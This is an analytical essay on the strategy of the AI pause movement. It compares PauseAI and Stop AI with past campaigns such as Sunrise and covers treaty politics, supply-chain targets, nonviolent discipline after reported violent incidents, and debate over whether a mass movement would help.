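Momentum taught activists to change opinion within one country until its government gave way. An AI pause would need agreement from the AI companies and from at least the United States and China. A former software engineer at the November rally told AFP that OpenAI would take the lead if Anthropic alone slowed down, and that China would if the United States alone did. Sunrise faced a global problem too, but it could offer Americans jobs and cleaner energy whatever China did.

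PauseAI has two answers. A few governments could begin treaty talks and let others join later, as happened with the treaty on blinding laser weapons and others. Or activists could focus on the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that companies use to train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any one of the three stopped, the rest of the industry would have to stop too. This is good power analysis, because it gives a campaign in the Netherlands, where ASML is based, its own target. PauseAI would still have to explain why a Dutch government should give up so much business, and it had no organized groups in Asia in mid-2026.

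The demand is also technical. Momentum advised founders to choose a demand that people understand immediately and to postpone arguments about policy. "Pause AI" is easy to understand, but campaigners disagree about when a pause should end. PauseAI wants it to last until developers know how to proceed safely and under democratic control. WeMove Europe wants companies to prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed to "pace the frontier," and a volunteer without technical training would struggle to tell whether that was a victory. Sunrise had the same difficulty in 2020, when its members had to decide what they would accept instead of a full Green New Deal. A treaty campaign would need to settle such questions before it became large.

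The issue also has no obvious constituency. Cosecha could organize immigrants and a union can organize nurses, but extinction threatens everyone equally, so no group has a special reason to act. Da Rui and Fournes expect the movement to grow faster once people see it as protecting themselves, not only future generations.

Employees of AI companies may be the most promising group for structure-based organizing. They work in a few known places, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence. They could withdraw the kind of cooperation that Momentum's theory of power depends on. Astral Codex Ten describes two attempts to organize them, a coalition across the major companies and a proposed union focused on safety. Neither needs a mass march, but both need the skills that Jane McAlevey taught, which Momentum mostly left out.

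Support from both parties is harder to reconcile with Momentum's teaching. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the United States Senate, which neither party is likely to have alone. Momentum encouraged activists to divide the public and trusted that neutral people would come to their side. Felix De Simone, who worked in environmental policy before joining PauseAI US, told Transformer that the movement must avoid the party polarization of climate change "at all costs."

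There is some basis for a broader alliance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America, as well as PauseAI. But signing a statement is much easier than campaigning together. Most of Irreplaceable's well-known partners are progressive groups, and the conservative Humans First works separately. A strategy based on movement ecology would probably keep the two groups apart and have each persuade its own side.

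The last difficulty is time. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, warns that AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. If she is right, a new institute that needed Sunrise's four years would come too late to help, and so would Irreplaceable's plan for binding rules by 2030. Rodriguez admits that such predictions are difficult and that there may be more time. If there are ten years, an institute founded now could train several generations of organizers.

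Da Rui and Fournes reply that short timelines make early preparation more important, because a movement must be able to act when an event briefly makes a pause politically possible. This is a good argument for training people who have already joined, but a weaker one for first building a separate school. Parts of Momentum's model, such as mass training and a plan for absorbing newcomers, would suit almost any AI group and could be ready within months. But Momentum also relies on polarization and vague demands, which would suit a treaty campaign badly.

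### Nonviolent discipline

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and Stop AI later said it had removed Kirchner from the group in 2025.

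The man police arrested over the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had written on PauseAI's public chat server that it was "time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Stop AI said he had also joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting there.

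Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both groups, thinks constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people should not confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology. He also warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do." Two cases are too few to show whether the movement's warnings push people toward violence or its activities draw them away from it, and both could be true of different people.

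Training would probably have done little to prevent either incident. Kirchner was an experienced activist who had helped found his group, so he presumably knew its rule against violence. The man police arrested in April had taken part only in online forums, according to the groups, and probably would not have attended a course. James Lawson's workshops in Nashville addressed a different problem, preparing protesters to stay calm when others attacked them.

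An organization can still control who speaks and acts for it. PauseAI requires members to sign a code of conduct, and its central office can take away a chapter's right to use the name. PauseAI also promises to publicly break with any group that advocates violence. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages.

Discipline will matter more if the movement grows. People in the AI world quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home, but Transformer found many outsiders joking about it online, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. A group that recruits thousands of people from the public will get some who think this way. Before a tense protest, trainers would need to explain why the group rejects violence, while members still have time to argue about it or leave.

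### Would a mass movement help?

Supporters of a mass movement argue that politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no reason to act on them. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes compare a politician in her position to someone choosing a restaurant for a date, for whom a crowded, mediocre place is safer because nobody will blame them if the food is bad. Similarly, an organized group of voters would make concern about AI a safer position for a politician to take.

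They also use the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians take a movement seriously when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. By this standard, the AI pause movement has few but committed members and problems with unity. Astral Codex Ten, which sides with PauseAI Global, says Global and PauseAI US split bitterly.

Anton Leicht, a critic of the idea, wrote in 2025 that such a movement would probably be captured by "reductive overtones" and would confuse the policy debate. He also thought that protesters whom the public saw as cranks would damage the reputation of serious organizations. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the water use of data centers as an example. This danger is real if half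 of PauseAI's recruits care more about other issues.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the experts underestimate the public. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who joined the February march in London because of present-day harms came to support a pause after discussing it together. Those who stayed for the discussion were probably the most open to persuasion, but their example suggests that good training could win over some newcomers. Rogers also points out that unpopular protests can help moderate groups. Insulate Britain annoyed drivers by blocking major roads, but her organization's research found that it drew far more attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

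Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. Parliament banned the trade 20 years after the campaign's main committee was founded in 1787. AI pause activists who expect superintelligence within a few years would need to succeed much faster.

Some recent evidence also supports the skeptics. Soon after Coxon's resignation, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, went to Washington to meet one member of Congress. At least six turned up, according to thezvi, and asked how much time was left and what they should do. Soares had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention. One insider's warning had frightened them more than any march, and they came without pressure from a mass movement. But lawmakers who rush to a meeting after alarming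 news can lose interest just as quickly, and that would be harder if organized voters in their districts kept asking what they had done.
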